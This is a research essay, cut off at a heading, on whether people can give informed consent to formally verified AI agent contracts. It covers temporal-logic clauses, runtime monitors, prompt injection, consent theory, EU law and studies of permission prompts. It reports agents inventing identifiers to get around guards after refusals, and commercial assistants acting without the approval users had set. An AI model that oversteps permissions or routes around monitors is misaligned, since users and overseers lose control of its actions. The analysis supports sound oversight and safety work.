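# Can people meaningfully consent to formal guarantees about what an AI agent will do?

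## What is a person asked to approve when an agent comes with a formal guarantee?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses software tools to act on a person's behalf. While a chatbot can suggest a flight, an agent with access to a booking site, a payment service and a mailbox can buy the ticket and forward the receipt to the traveller's employer. Each request the agent makes to a piece of software, such as an order to pay an airline $310, is a tool call. The model chooses each call based on the results of earlier ones, so nobody can list in advance everything it will do. It can make mistakes, and it can follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in an email or a web page, an attack known as prompt injection.

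People who delegate work to such a system want limits on what it may do. They could approve every action themselves, but as Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), that defeats much of the purpose of delegating, and training a model to follow instructions only makes compliance more likely. Formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematical proof to reason about programs, offer stricter limits. A specification states in a formal language what the agent may do. An agent contract is a specification of what an agent will and will not do, together with the assumptions under which it holds. A formal guarantee is a proof, or a deterministic check by software outside the model, that the agent's behaviour stays within its contract as long as those assumptions are true.

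Few people who use agents could read such a contract. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses 583 lines of Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, to write 45 rules for customer-service agents in retail, air travel and telecoms. An ordinary user would get a plain-language summary and a button to press. Pressing it is informed approval only if the user could have refused and understands the consequences that matter, which depend on exactly what the guarantee covers.

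### A travel assistant with three clauses

Suppose a travel assistant can search for flights and hotels, pay through a payment tool, send email and tidy the traveller's mailbox. Before it starts work, its provider asks the traveller to approve a contract with three clauses.

| Clause | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Payments through the payment tool total at most $500. | G (paid ≤ 500) |
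| Attachments | File attachments go only to listed addresses. | G (Call(send) ∧ attachment → recipients ⊆ Listed) |
| Deletion | The assistant never calls the mail-deletion tool. | G ¬Call(delete) |

The notation comes from temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events, which *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applies to agents. G means that what follows holds at every step of the run. Call(send) is true at a step where the assistant proposes to use the email tool. The sign ∧ means "and", → means "if, then", ¬ means "not", and ⊆ means "all belong to". The checking software keeps "paid" as a running total that includes the payment under consideration.

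All of this rests on an assumption, which we can call A: every action of the assistant passes through the checked tools. It has no other way to spend money, send files or touch the mailbox. The whole contract is therefore a conditional:

A → (Budget ∧ Attachments ∧ Deletion)

When checking happens during execution, each call is checked before it goes through. Suppose the assistant has a $500 limit, has paid $310 for a flight and $150 for a hotel, and now proposes to pay $60 for an airport transfer. The checker adds the $60 to its total, gets $520, and blocks the payment. The total goes back to $460, and the assistant has to find a transfer for $40 or less, or give up on it.

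A proof before execution covers the whole plan rather than each call. The plan "buy a flight for at most $300, then a hotel for at most $200" stays within the $500 budget whichever flight and hotel the assistant finds. If the flight limit were $350, the proof would fail, because one possible run would cost $550. With call-by-call checks alone, the assistant might spend $350 on a non-refundable flight and then discover that no hotel costs $150 or less. The traveller would have no hotel, even though the assistant had broken no clause.

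### Where the guarantee comes from

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, combine the two methods. Their system, Soteria, records a run as a trace, a list of the tools that the agent called, the arguments it passed and the results that came back. Each tool has a precondition and a postcondition: a payment tool may require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and must then return a confirmation number. On top of these come rules over the history of actions. One airline rule lets the agent cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. Slightly simplified, it becomes:

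∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true

Every call that cancels a reservation comes after a call that checked the same reservation and found that none of its flights had been flown.

Before the agent acts, a language model drafts a plan in a small programming language, with branches for what the tools might return. An automated verifier called Dafny then checks whether every call meets its precondition, whether the plan can get stuck, and whether every path through it obeys the rules. One example from He and colleagues is a plan that looks up a booking and cancels it if it was made no more than 24 hours ago. Dafny rejects this plan because no path checks whether the flight has already been flown, and the model uses the error message to try again. During the run, a monitor provisionally adds each proposed call to the record of the run so far, evaluates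 the rules on the longer record, and blocks the call if a rule would fail.

Across 207 tasks with four models, agents under Soteria never broke a rule, while no competing method avoided violations in more than 93% of its runs on any benchmark. The monitor accounts for most of this result. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.4-mini with verified plans but no monitor still committed 12 violations, because the model that carries out a plan may depart from it.

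A monitor is itself a program and may contain bugs. To address this, Sankar and colleagues prove in Lean that their checker allows a call exactly when the call satisfies the mathematical meaning of the policy. In their customer-service tests, agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls without the checker and none with it. Ciliberto and colleagues instead require the agent to attach a proof to each tool call. A small trusted program then only has to check the proof, which is easier than producing one.

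### A promise with an "if" in it

Engineers who design aircraft or power systems have long written contracts that separate what a component promises from what it needs from its surroundings. Xiao and colleagues apply this "assume-guarantee" form to agents. In their example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. A run satisfies the contract when the implication "if the assumption, then the guarantee" is true of it, and an implication is true whenever its first half is false. So if the policy service fails to supply valid information, an agent that refunds too much has not broken its contract. Their monitor attributes such a case to the environment, which helps an operator find the fault afterwards but does not recover the money.

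The travel contract also depends on an assumption, but one that is harder to monitor. A monitor can detect a malformed reply from a policy service, but not a payment that never reaches it. Computer security has long used the term "reference monitor" for a checker that examines every request before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) makes explicit the usual assumption that an attacker may influence everything the agent reads but cannot bypass or disable the monitor, or change the policy. The theorem of Sankar and colleagues similarly requires that every consequential call pass through the monitor, and also that the monitor's observations match the real state of the accounts.

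The guarantee still has value. Someone can establish A once, by examining how the system is built, and reuse the result for any model that runs inside it. Ciliberto and colleagues propose letting both parties verify which software is running before they sign. But the traveller cannot do either from an approval screen, so she has to trust the provider or an auditor that A holds. A summary that leaves out A presents a conditional promise as an unconditional one.

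### What she gets for her approval

If A holds, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction can make the payment tool pay out more than $500. This protection is very valuable and does not depend on the model's character. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a travel agency's agent that tries to book a partner hotel for the commission. Their contract requires a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the checking program blocks the booking without detecting the conflict of interest.

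The three clauses don't cover whether the trip is any good. An assistant that books the wrong week for $480 satisfies all of them, and so does one that does nothing. On one benchmark of long computer tasks, Soteria's agents followed every rule in every run but successfully completed only 9.3% to 18.6% of the tasks, depending on the model. That was still better than every rival. Sankar and colleagues ran a second set of tests in which agents could read records but could not change anything. The success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

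A contract can also cover whether the task gets done. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one whose goal is confirmed bookings for three nights and a granted visa, and the agency collects its €300 fee only by proving that the goal has been met. The traveller's three clauses set no such goal, and they also allow some kinds of harm. The assistant could still paste a passport number into the body of an email, since the attachment clause covers only files, or pay the full $500 to a fraudulent website.

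### Four steps at which meaning can get lost

A proof shows that the agent's tool calls satisfy the specification. Something can be lost at four steps between the traveller's wish and what happens to her money, files and mail, and the proof helps only with the last step, and only partly.

The traveller wants not to overspend, but the budget clause in the specification counts only payments made through the payment tool, so it misses a hotel room that she will pay for at check-in. Ciliberto and colleagues word their own €2,000 travel budget to count commitments, including fees, which would cover the hotel. A checker would enforce either wording equally strictly, and as they observe, enforcement cannot correct an agreement whose terms are wrong.

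Even careful people find small shifts of this kind hard to avoid. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) start with the example of a calendar agent that moves a meeting and tells a colleague that the reason is an appointment for a sexually transmitted disease. They ask what each affected person values, then turn those values into requirements and the requirements into specifications. One requirement is that the agent "promptly notify" the other attendees when an event changes. The specification turns this into a rule that one email to each attendee must directly follow each update. This defines "promptly" by the order of tool calls, and an empty email would count as notice unless another rule forbids it.

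Part of a written policy can be lost when it is formalised. Sankar et al. formalised only the part of each company policy that a tool check can enforce, then had a language model judge whole conversations against the original text. No forbidden call got through the checker, but the judge still found a breach of the written policy in 5.6% of conversations, compared with 9.7% without the checker. These figures are rough because the judge is fallible. He et al. needed a few hours to formalise the rules for each benchmark, with a language model writing the drafts. While auditing their results, they still found that some rules were encoded wrongly and others were missing, and their perfect score is measured against the corrected rules.

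In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) regard this step as the bottleneck of the whole field. They cite a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. Its output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%, and the best specially trained model reached 34.2%. Those models are long out of date and the rates will be better now, but a specification can still be well formed and pass every automatic check without meaning what was intended. In that case, a successful proof gives false assurance.

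Proof can help a little even here. *Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine whose users state a short property, for instance that secret data never reach the agent's context. The system then tries to prove in Lean that the long policy preserves this property over histories of any length, or to find a counterexample. This leaves a person with less to read, though somebody still has to get the short property right.

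A plain-language summary of a specification can be wrong even when the proof is correct, because the proof covers only the formula. "The assistant cannot spend more than $500" is shorter and easier to read than the budget clause, but it is false because it omits the words "through the payment tool". When Sankar and colleagues' checker refuses a call, it returns the rule that failed and a plain-language hint, which they say is unverified. Xiao and colleagues translate each formula back into ordinary language so that a person can review it. This is sensible, but the monitor enforces the formula whether or not the translation matches it.

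A person can misunderstand an accurate summary of a guarantee and so approve something other than what she thinks. Suppose the screen reads "The assistant will never use the mail-deletion tool", and this is true. The traveller may well conclude that her mail is safe. But the assistant can still archive a message, mark it as spam, or set up a filter that hides every later message from the same sender, if its mail tools include those functions.

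*From the specification to events in the world.* The checker works only with tool calls and what the tools report. If the payment tool records $150 and the hotel later charges $180, the running total is wrong and the checker cannot detect the error. He and colleagues explicitly assume that each tool behaves as its postcondition describes. Xiao and colleagues trust the surrounding software to report events faithfully. They also examined prompt injections that got past their monitor in recorded runs. In 82% of these, the agent made no malicious tool call. Some attacks diverted the agent from its task, and others worked through the text of its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call with legitimate values, such as sending an attachment to a listed address whose owner should not have that file.

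Agents may also find their own way round a rule. Dantas and colleagues report a study of customer-service agents in which a guard blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, though, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, partly because the agents invented user identifiers or tried other unsafe routes after a refusal. This is a single study, and the survey grades its evidence as weak, but it suggests checking what neighbouring tools can do before approving a clause about one named tool, like the deletion clause.

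### One action, a plan or a standing contract

What the traveller approves also depends on when she is asked. A permission prompt covers one action just before it happens, such as paying $310 to an airline. She can see the amount and the payee, and she doesn't need formal logic to judge them. Her answer doesn't cover the agent's next action.

A plan covers more. "Book the cheapest direct flight under $350, otherwise take the train" includes payments whose amount and recipient nobody knows yet. How much the traveller approves depends on whether the plan binds the agent. Soteria normally treats the plan as guidance, so the agent may make any other call that breaks no rule, such as looking up a second reservation. A traveller who approves a plan in this mode has in effect approved the rules, and the plan is only an example of what the agent might do. A strict mode, meant for high-stakes work,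 blocks every call that the plan does not contain at that point.

When she approves a standing contract, she accepts in advance every run that stays within its three clauses, including five payments of $100 to a company she has never heard of. She should therefore ask how bad the worst permitted run would be, an unfamiliar question for someone used to judging individual cases. Whether people still do better with one such decision than with many small ones is an empirical question. A contract approved in advance can also include prompts for doubtful cases. Doshi and colleagues, for example, sort actions into those the software blocks, those it requires, those it allows without asking, and those it asks the user to confirm.

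*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in which individual users, rather than the company that builds the agent, can influence the permissions. Eleven had formally grounded specifications, twelve enforced their rules deterministically, and twelve tried to spare users the work of writing rules. Of these last twelve, five had deterministic enforcement and two others had formal specifications. So no system combined precise rules, reliable enforcement and a simple approval screen, as the travel contract assumes. None had formally verified enforcement either, meaning a proof that the enforcing program enforces the rules correctly.

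The survey closed in June 2026, and the proofs by Sankar and colleagues date from November, so at least one research system now has verified enforcement. That system enforces a company's policy on the company's own agents, not a contract that a user has chosen.

Michael and Roesner tried five commercial products in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. Four relied at least partly on asking the user to approve single actions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. Claude created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, which makes Claude. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings. It opened Gmail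 in that browser without asking, although the same product asked for permission when it used the ordinary Gmail connection. A clause about the mail tools would have covered the ordinary connection but not the browser.

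## What would make the approval count as consent?

Suppose the traveller reads the summary of her three clauses and presses "Approve". The assistant pays $310 for a flight through the payment tool and reserves a hotel room for which she will owe $260 at check-in, so the trip costs her $570. The assistant has kept to its contract, because the budget clause counts only payments through the tool. But she took the screen to mean that the whole trip could cost no more than $500. Whether she consented to the extra $70 depends on what consent requires, which philosophers and lawyers disagree about.

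They agree that consent matters because it changes what one person may do to another. It makes the difference between a guest and a trespasser, or between surgery and battery. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024), an article on privacy law, calls this effect "moral magic", a name borrowed from the philosopher Heidi Hurd. The provider may spend the traveller's money and read her mail only if her click has that effect.

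### Authorising something, or satisfying a rule

Writers on medical ethics usually list five elements of informed consent: the doctor discloses the relevant facts, and the patient understands them, decides voluntarily, is competent to decide, and consents. Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, accept this list as a description of institutional rules but not as a definition of informed consent. A physician who needs an operation may already know everything relevant, so she can give informed consent without disclosure. They add that competence is always relative to a particular task. The same patient may be competent to decide about a simple, low-risk procedure but not a complicated and dangerous one.

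They distinguish two concepts called "informed consent". The more demanding one is autonomous authorisation, in which a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorises someone to act. Authorising means using whatever right or control one has to give another person the right to act, and accepting some responsibility for what follows. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal has not given permission for it, and a patient who simply obeys the doctor may not have either. By that measure, a traveller who presses "Approve" just to get rid of the box has not authorised the agent to do anything.

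Effective consent, by contrast, is whatever satisfies an institution's rules. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who donates a kidney to her twin sister after careful discussion, in a state where people must be 21 to consent to surgery. Carol has autonomously authorised the operation, but her consent is not effective. The opposite can happen under a North Carolina statute they cite, which treats a signed form as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even when the patient did not. Similarly, a logged click on an approval screen can easily become effective consent even if the user did not understand what they approved.

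Faden and Beauchamp think that institutions should design their rules to produce real authorisations. Other things being equal, they consider one set of rules better than another if it produces more autonomous authorisations, rejects fewer of them, and accepts fewer approvals that are not autonomous. Suppose 100 travellers press "Approve" and 60 of them understand the contract. A plain button accepts all 100 approvals, including 40 that it should not. If the provider adds a question about the hotel, perhaps 50 of the 60 answer correctly and 5 of the other 40 guess right. Mistaken acceptances fall from 40 to 5, but the screen rejects 10 people who understood the contract. Neither screen is better on every count, but for an agent with access to someone's savings, 40 mistaken acceptances are surely worse than 10 people having to try again.

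### Must she know how it works?

A patient agrees to have her appendix removed by keyhole surgery. She cannot name the instruments or say what the surgeon will do with them, but she knows that she will be under general anaesthetic, how long she is likely to be off work, what the main risks are and what the alternatives are. If consent required knowledge of the mechanism, hers would be invalid, and so would that of almost every patient who is not a surgeon, which few people would accept.

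A retired surgeon who needs the same operation may know every step of it, but not have been told that a recent heart scan shows the anaesthetic is dangerous for him. His consent is defective despite his knowledge of the mechanism, because consent mainly requires understanding the consequences, and he is wrong about what may happen to him.

The mechanism sometimes matters too. A patient whose religion forbids blood transfusions cares how the surgeon would replace lost blood, even if she would recover equally well either way. A patient who does not know that she must fast before surgery is in danger, because the low risk she heard about assumes an empty stomach. She can understand that condition without knowing any physiology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a person consents to an act "under a certain description". A good description includes whatever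 could change the person's decision, which sometimes means parts of the mechanism.

The traveller therefore needs to know how much money the trip could cost her, but she doesn't need to understand temporal logic or know that someone proved the checker correct in Lean. She also needs to know Assumption A, that every action passes through the checked tools, because the promised limit depends on it, just as a patient needs to be told to fast. She may also care that the assistant reads her whole mailbox to find one booking reference, even if nothing leaks.

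The comparison with surgery is too favourable to agents in one respect. A patient can safely know little about technique because medical schools, licensing boards and courts oversee surgeons. The traveller may have only the provider's word that assumption A holds. It is safe not to understand a mechanism only if someone competent has checked it and will take responsibility if it fails.

### What follows when she has misunderstood

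On the autonomy account, the traveller did not authorise the $70, because she was wrong about the most she could spend, which was the main thing she had to understand. Her mistake does not necessarily invalidate the rest of her approval, since she knew that the assistant would buy a flight and wanted it to.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, would turn this account into a legal standard they call demonstrably informed consent. Whoever drafts the terms would have to produce reliable evidence that the other person understands the consequential ones. They point out that companies already test employees' comprehension in online ethics training, and their preliminary experiments suggest that similar methods could work here. Under this standard, a provider with no evidence that the traveller understood the gap in the budget clause could not rely on her click.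 The standard is only a proposal so far, and a provider would still have to decide which terms are consequential.

Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, treat consent as a way to waive particular rights and obligations, in a controlled way, through communication between two parties. A patient who agrees to an appendix operation waives her right not to be cut open for that purpose but keeps her right to careful treatment. On this view, consent can never be fully specific or fully explicit, and more specific consent is not always ethically better. If so, poor understanding tends to narrow what a person has consented to rather than invalidate the consent altogether. The traveller has waived her objection to payments of up to $500 through the payment tool. She was not asked on the screen to accept a debt to a hotel, so the provider has no waiver for that.

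On this account, a contract made of prohibitions can allow actions that the person never permitted. The checker allows every call that no clause forbids, but a person who waives some claims keeps all the others. The software therefore permits the hotel reservation, although the traveller never agreed to it. A longer list of prohibitions leaves fewer such cases but does not eliminate them. A provider that wants a real waiver has to tell people what the agent may do as well as what it may not.

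Contract law has dealt with the same problem on a much larger scale, because people seldom read standard terms. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the few terms she has bargained over and to the general type of deal. She gives only blanket assent to the rest, which covers terms that are not unreasonable and do not undercut what she bargained for. Hillman and Rachlinski conclude in *Standard Form Contracting in the Electronic Age* (2002) that courts should apply this theory to online contracts as they do to paper ones. They combine it with two existing doctrines, under which courts refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms or terms that defeat reasonable expectations.

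Under blanket assent, the traveller would be bound by an ordinary clause about how long the provider keeps its logs, even though she never looked at it. But if the screen offered "a trip for up to $500", she would not be bound by a small-print definition that leaves out the hotel, because it would undercut the main term. This kind of protection is weak in practice. Section 211 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, similarly protects customers from terms that the drafter should know they would reject, but judges rarely cite it, and it rarely helps the customer when they do.

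The discussion so far has been about the traveller's state of mind. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent* (2011), also consider the other party. Writing about medical research, they object that the autonomy account doesn't give investigators fair notice of when consent is valid, and that it extends their responsibility for what participants understand beyond reasonable limits. They argue that consent can be valid if the parties dealt fairly with each other, even if one understood less than the autonomy account requires. Sreenivasan, in the Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*, likewise denies that valid consent requires understanding the standard disclosure.

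On the fair-transaction view, the traveller's consent probably stands, and she bears the $70 loss, if the provider explained the budget clause clearly, put no pressure on her and had no reason to suspect a mistake. If the provider had tested the screen and knew that half its users misread it, going ahead would be unfair, and the same misunderstanding would invalidate her consent. This is a sensible way to divide responsibility, because no provider can know for certain what a customer has understood. But it rewards a provider for not finding out whether users misread the screen, unless fairness includes a duty to test. A company that serves a million people with one screen can afford to test it, while the traveller has no comparable way of discovering her own mistake.

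### A weaker licence and stronger duties

Solove doubts that better screens will do much good, at least for personal data. In the United States, companies typically post a privacy notice and treat anyone who does not opt out as having agreed. European law demands an express act of agreement instead. In his view both approaches produce mostly fictional consent, since people cannot assess how companies will later use their data, and short notices leave out what matters. He would accept the fiction and weaken its effect. Such "murky consent" would give a company only a limited licence, revocable and open to challenge by regulators, and the company would owe four duties:

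- It must obtain consent appropriately, with stronger methods for greater risks. An opt-out may do for trivial matters, while a serious risk may call for warnings and a pause that prevents a snap decision.
- It must not thwart reasonable expectations, whatever the notice says.
- It must put the person's interests before its own.
- It must not create an unreasonable risk of harm to the person or to society.

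The duty about expectations would probably decide the hotel case. Most people would expect a travel budget to include the room, so their approval would not cover a budget that left it out, however many times they clicked to approve. The duty of loyalty would forbid the assistant from choosing a partner hotel for the commission. Ciliberto and colleagues handle that case with a clause about hotel ratings, but Solove's duty would apply even without that clause.

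He also warns that a more formal procedure can make matters worse. Many people accept cookies only to make the pop-up disappear, but companies then have documented consent, which may encourage them to do more with the data. An agent contract could have the same effect. A proof shows that the agent keeps to the clauses, and people could easily treat it as if it also strengthened the traveller's agreement to them.

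Solove confines his argument to privacy, and it fits some clauses better than others. A limit of $500 is much easier to grasp than what a company might infer from ten years of email. In *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019), Richards and Hartzog describe consent as defective when it is unwitting, coerced or incapacitated. They trust digital consent most when people have to choose infrequently, when the possible harm is vivid, and when people have reason to take the choice seriously. A standing contract meets the first condition because the traveller decides once. An overdrawn account is a vivid harm, but a mail filter that silently hides messages from the airline is not. The further a choice departs from these conditions, the more Richards and Hartzog would rely on duties that make companies trustworthy.

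Other scholars would give consent an even smaller role. Bietti, in *Consent as a Free Pass* (2020), denies that agreeing to a platform's terms can morally change the rights it is supposed to change, and objects that it burdens people with decisions they cannot meaningfully make. Corren, in *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (2023), wants regulators to count that burden when they write rules, just as they count the costs of regulation to firms. Dropping consent altogether would be a problem, because some questions depend entirely on what the person wants. No regulator can say whether this traveller should spend $500 or $900, or whether she minds an assistant reading her mail. Assumption A is different. Nobody would choose to have it false, and most people could not check it, so it makes little sense to ask them to consent to the risk, and the provider should have a duty to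 make it true.

### Why this does not forbid delegation

People hire accountants, solicitors and travel agents so they do not have to understand everything themselves. If approval counted only when the traveller could foresee every tool call, she could never delegate anything useful, and the same standard would rule out hiring a human travel agent.

Faden and Beauchamp avoid this result by requiring substantial rather than full understanding. They also allow broad authorisation, in which one person lets another act within general guidelines. A patient could even autonomously authorise her doctor to make all the decisions about her treatment, provided she understands that she is handing them over, to whom, and what could come of it. Similarly, the traveller should know that the assistant may choose any airline and how much she could lose if it chooses badly, but she need not foresee which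 airline it will choose.

An enforced contract makes broad authorisation easier to understand, because it limits the worst that can happen. Few people could say what a human travel agent with their credit card might do at worst, but the traveller can know that the payment tool will not pay out more than $500, if A holds. The reply leaves "substantial" rather vague, and Faden and Beauchamp decline to name a percentage of approvals that must be autonomous. The standard can be more definite for an agent contract, because the contract specifies what is allowed in every case it covers, and a person's expectations either match that or do not.

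### What European law requires at the end of 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The company must be able to show that it obtained consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing. Different purposes generally need separate consent, so one button should not cover both booking a flight and using the traveller's mail to train a model.

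These rules apply only to personal data, so they do not determine whether the traveller agreed to a payment. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for processing data. A booking service can often rely on its contract with the customer instead, since it cannot book a seat without her name. Pressing "Approve" may therefore involve no GDPR consent, and a company can comply with the GDPR even if the traveller misunderstands the budget clause.

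The rules may change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Cornelißen (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026), a new article would expressly let companies process personal data without consent to develop and operate AI systems, on the ground of legitimate interest. Many providers already rely on that ground for training, although its use is legally disputed. The amendments are not yet law. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow.

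Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight, which is different from consent. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of thirty experts, argues that placing a person nominally "in the loop" is not enough, because that person needs the power to intervene, access to what is happening, authority to act and procedures to follow. Agents make all of these harder to provide. The overseer may see only the final result when the mistake happened in an earlier tool call, or the agent may act faster than anyone can review. A traveller who approved a contract last week and has not checked on the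 agent since is not overseeing it.

In December 2026 companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14, because an amending regulation of 8 July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples of the listed uses, such as sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. The list would cover an agent that screens applicants for an employer but probably not a personal travel assistant, so Article 14 would not protect this traveller even after 2027.

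### People who approved nothing

The traveller can give the assistant only the permissions that are hers to give, just as Carol could offer her own kidney but not somebody else's. The traveller's mailbox contains her sister's messages and a scan of her companion's passport, and her click does not waive their claims. If the assistant sends the passport to a listed address whose owner has no good reason to see it, the assistant complies with the attachment clause but may still wrong the companion.

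Other people's consent becomes relevant only when the assistant does something to which they have a claim, such as passing on a confidence. A hotel clerk who receives an ordinary enquiry has no such claim, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Asking everyone whose messages are in the mailbox would be hopeless, so their protection has to come mainly from duties. The GDPR already works this way to some extent. It exempts people who handle data for purely personal purposes, which probably covers the traveller, but not the companies that supply them with the means to do so. Those companies need a legal ground for processing the sister's messages, and if they rely on legitimate interest, they must weigh that interest against hers. Solove's duty to avoid unreasonable risk to society would similarly apply whether or not the user had agreed.

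The user should therefore be unable to remove certain clauses. She may raise her own budget to $900, but she should not be able to switch off a rule that protects her companion's passport. Doshi and colleagues begin their design method by asking what each affected person values, which is a reasonable way to find such rules. This problem is more pressing when a company uses the agent. The customer-service policies that Sankar and colleagues enforce are the company's own. A passenger who is refused a refund has approved none of them, and the company's approval, however well informed, cannot replace hers.

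### A working standard

When an agent contract covers a person's own money, data and accounts, her approval counts as informed consent if she can predict what the contract would allow in the cases that matter, knows its main assumptions, and can refuse or withdraw without undue burden.

A case matters if its answer could reasonably change her decision. For the travel contract, these five would be a fair start, assuming that the mail tools can create filters:

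| What the assistant tries to do | The contract's answer |
|---|---|
| Pay $60 when it has already paid $460 | Blocked |
| Reserve a $260 room, payable at check-in | Allowed |
| Send the itinerary as an attachment to an unlisted address | Blocked |
| Type a passport number into an email to that address | Allowed |
| Set up a filter that hides messages from the airline | Allowed |

Someone who expects "blocked" in every row has approved a stricter contract than the one she will get. She does not need to know why the checker gives each answer, just as the patient does not need to know how the surgeon ties a knot. The provider should not choose the cases alone, since it could pick cases that make the contract look strict. There should be more cases when the stakes are higher or the harm is harder to undo.

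The main assumptions are those whose failure would expose her to a loss she thinks she has ruled out. In this case, they are that the assistant cannot bypass the checked tools and that the payment tool reports the true amounts. She should also know who has verified these assumptions, even if only the provider has.

She can reasonably refuse if she can book the trip some other way without losing much time or money. If her employer insists on the assistant, she may predict every row of the table correctly and still not have consented freely. Being able to withdraw consent matters because people change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a patient's refusal counts even if she had agreed repeatedly before, and Solove calls the right to revoke a backstop for doubtful consent. Withdrawing consent should block the agent's next tool call. It cannot recover a non-refundable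 fare, so she needs to know before the purchase that she can't undo it.

Approval that falls short of this standard can still allow the agent to do a limited set of things, such as search for flights, draft emails and make bookings with free cancellation. The provider's duties apply in either case. The traveller with the $570 trip would have answered "blocked" in the second row, so her approval did not cover the hotel bill. The provider wrote the clause and could have tested how people read it, which is a good reason for the provider to pay the extra $70.

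## Do people examine permission requests before they approve them?

The traveller who ended up paying $570 may have misread the budget clause or never read it. Her approval can only be informed if she looks at what she is approving, and studies of other software give reason to doubt that she would. Most of these studies are older than AI agents and concern phone apps, browser warnings and cookie notices, but they are still useful because they distinguish several reasons why people approve things they would rather refuse. The evidence on agents dates from 2026, and there is much less of it.

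### Phone apps, 2011 to 2014

Before installing an app, early Android phones listed the permissions it requested, such as reading the user's contacts or sending text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) asked 308 Android users what they had looked at before their last download, and 17.5% mentioned the permissions. Since people may exaggerate how careful they are, the researchers also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security. Of the 24 who had installed an app without help before, four looked at the permissions, ten did not look but knew that the page listed them, and ten did not know that the list existed.

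Twenty-two of the 25 participants did check other users' reviews before installing, to find out whether the app was any good. Three of the ten who knew about the permissions said that they used to look at them but had stopped. One woman had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many requested it that she gradually stopped worrying. Still, a fifth of the participants could describe in detail an app that they had refused because of its permissions.

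Users who see a list of permissions before installing an app learn little about when the app will use them. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues therefore lent 36 people modified phones for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources, more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters came from apps that gave no sign of running, mostly while the screen was off. At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots of what they had been doing when an app tried to use something sensitive, such as their location or text messages. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the app did not seem to need the access. One participant, for example, did not know why an alarm clock needed their location.

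So people had preferences that their approval at installation did not express. But apps used the sensitive permissions 213 times an hour on average, and nobody could answer a question every 17 seconds. Asking only the first time would not solve the problem either, as Wijesekera and colleagues point out. Someone may allow a map app to read her location while she is using it, and later be surprised that it reads it all night. Users face the same difficulty with an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls.

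### Four reasons for a bad approval

At least four problems can lead people to approve a request they should have refused, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Suppose the travel assistant asks permission before every payment, email and change to the mailbox.

| Reason | What happens to the traveller | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | After forty similar boxes, she barely notices what the next one says. | Fewer boxes, or boxes that look different |
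| Reasonable inattention | All forty were harmless, so reading the next one does not seem worth her time. | Asking only when the answer is in doubt |
| Poor comprehension | She reads the box carefully but takes a limit on card payments for a limit on the whole trip. | Clearer wording that the provider has tested |
| Manipulative design | "Approve" is a bright button, and "Refuse" is hidden in a menu. | Duties on the provider |

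Real cases often mix these reasons, but some experiments manage to separate them.

### Habituation

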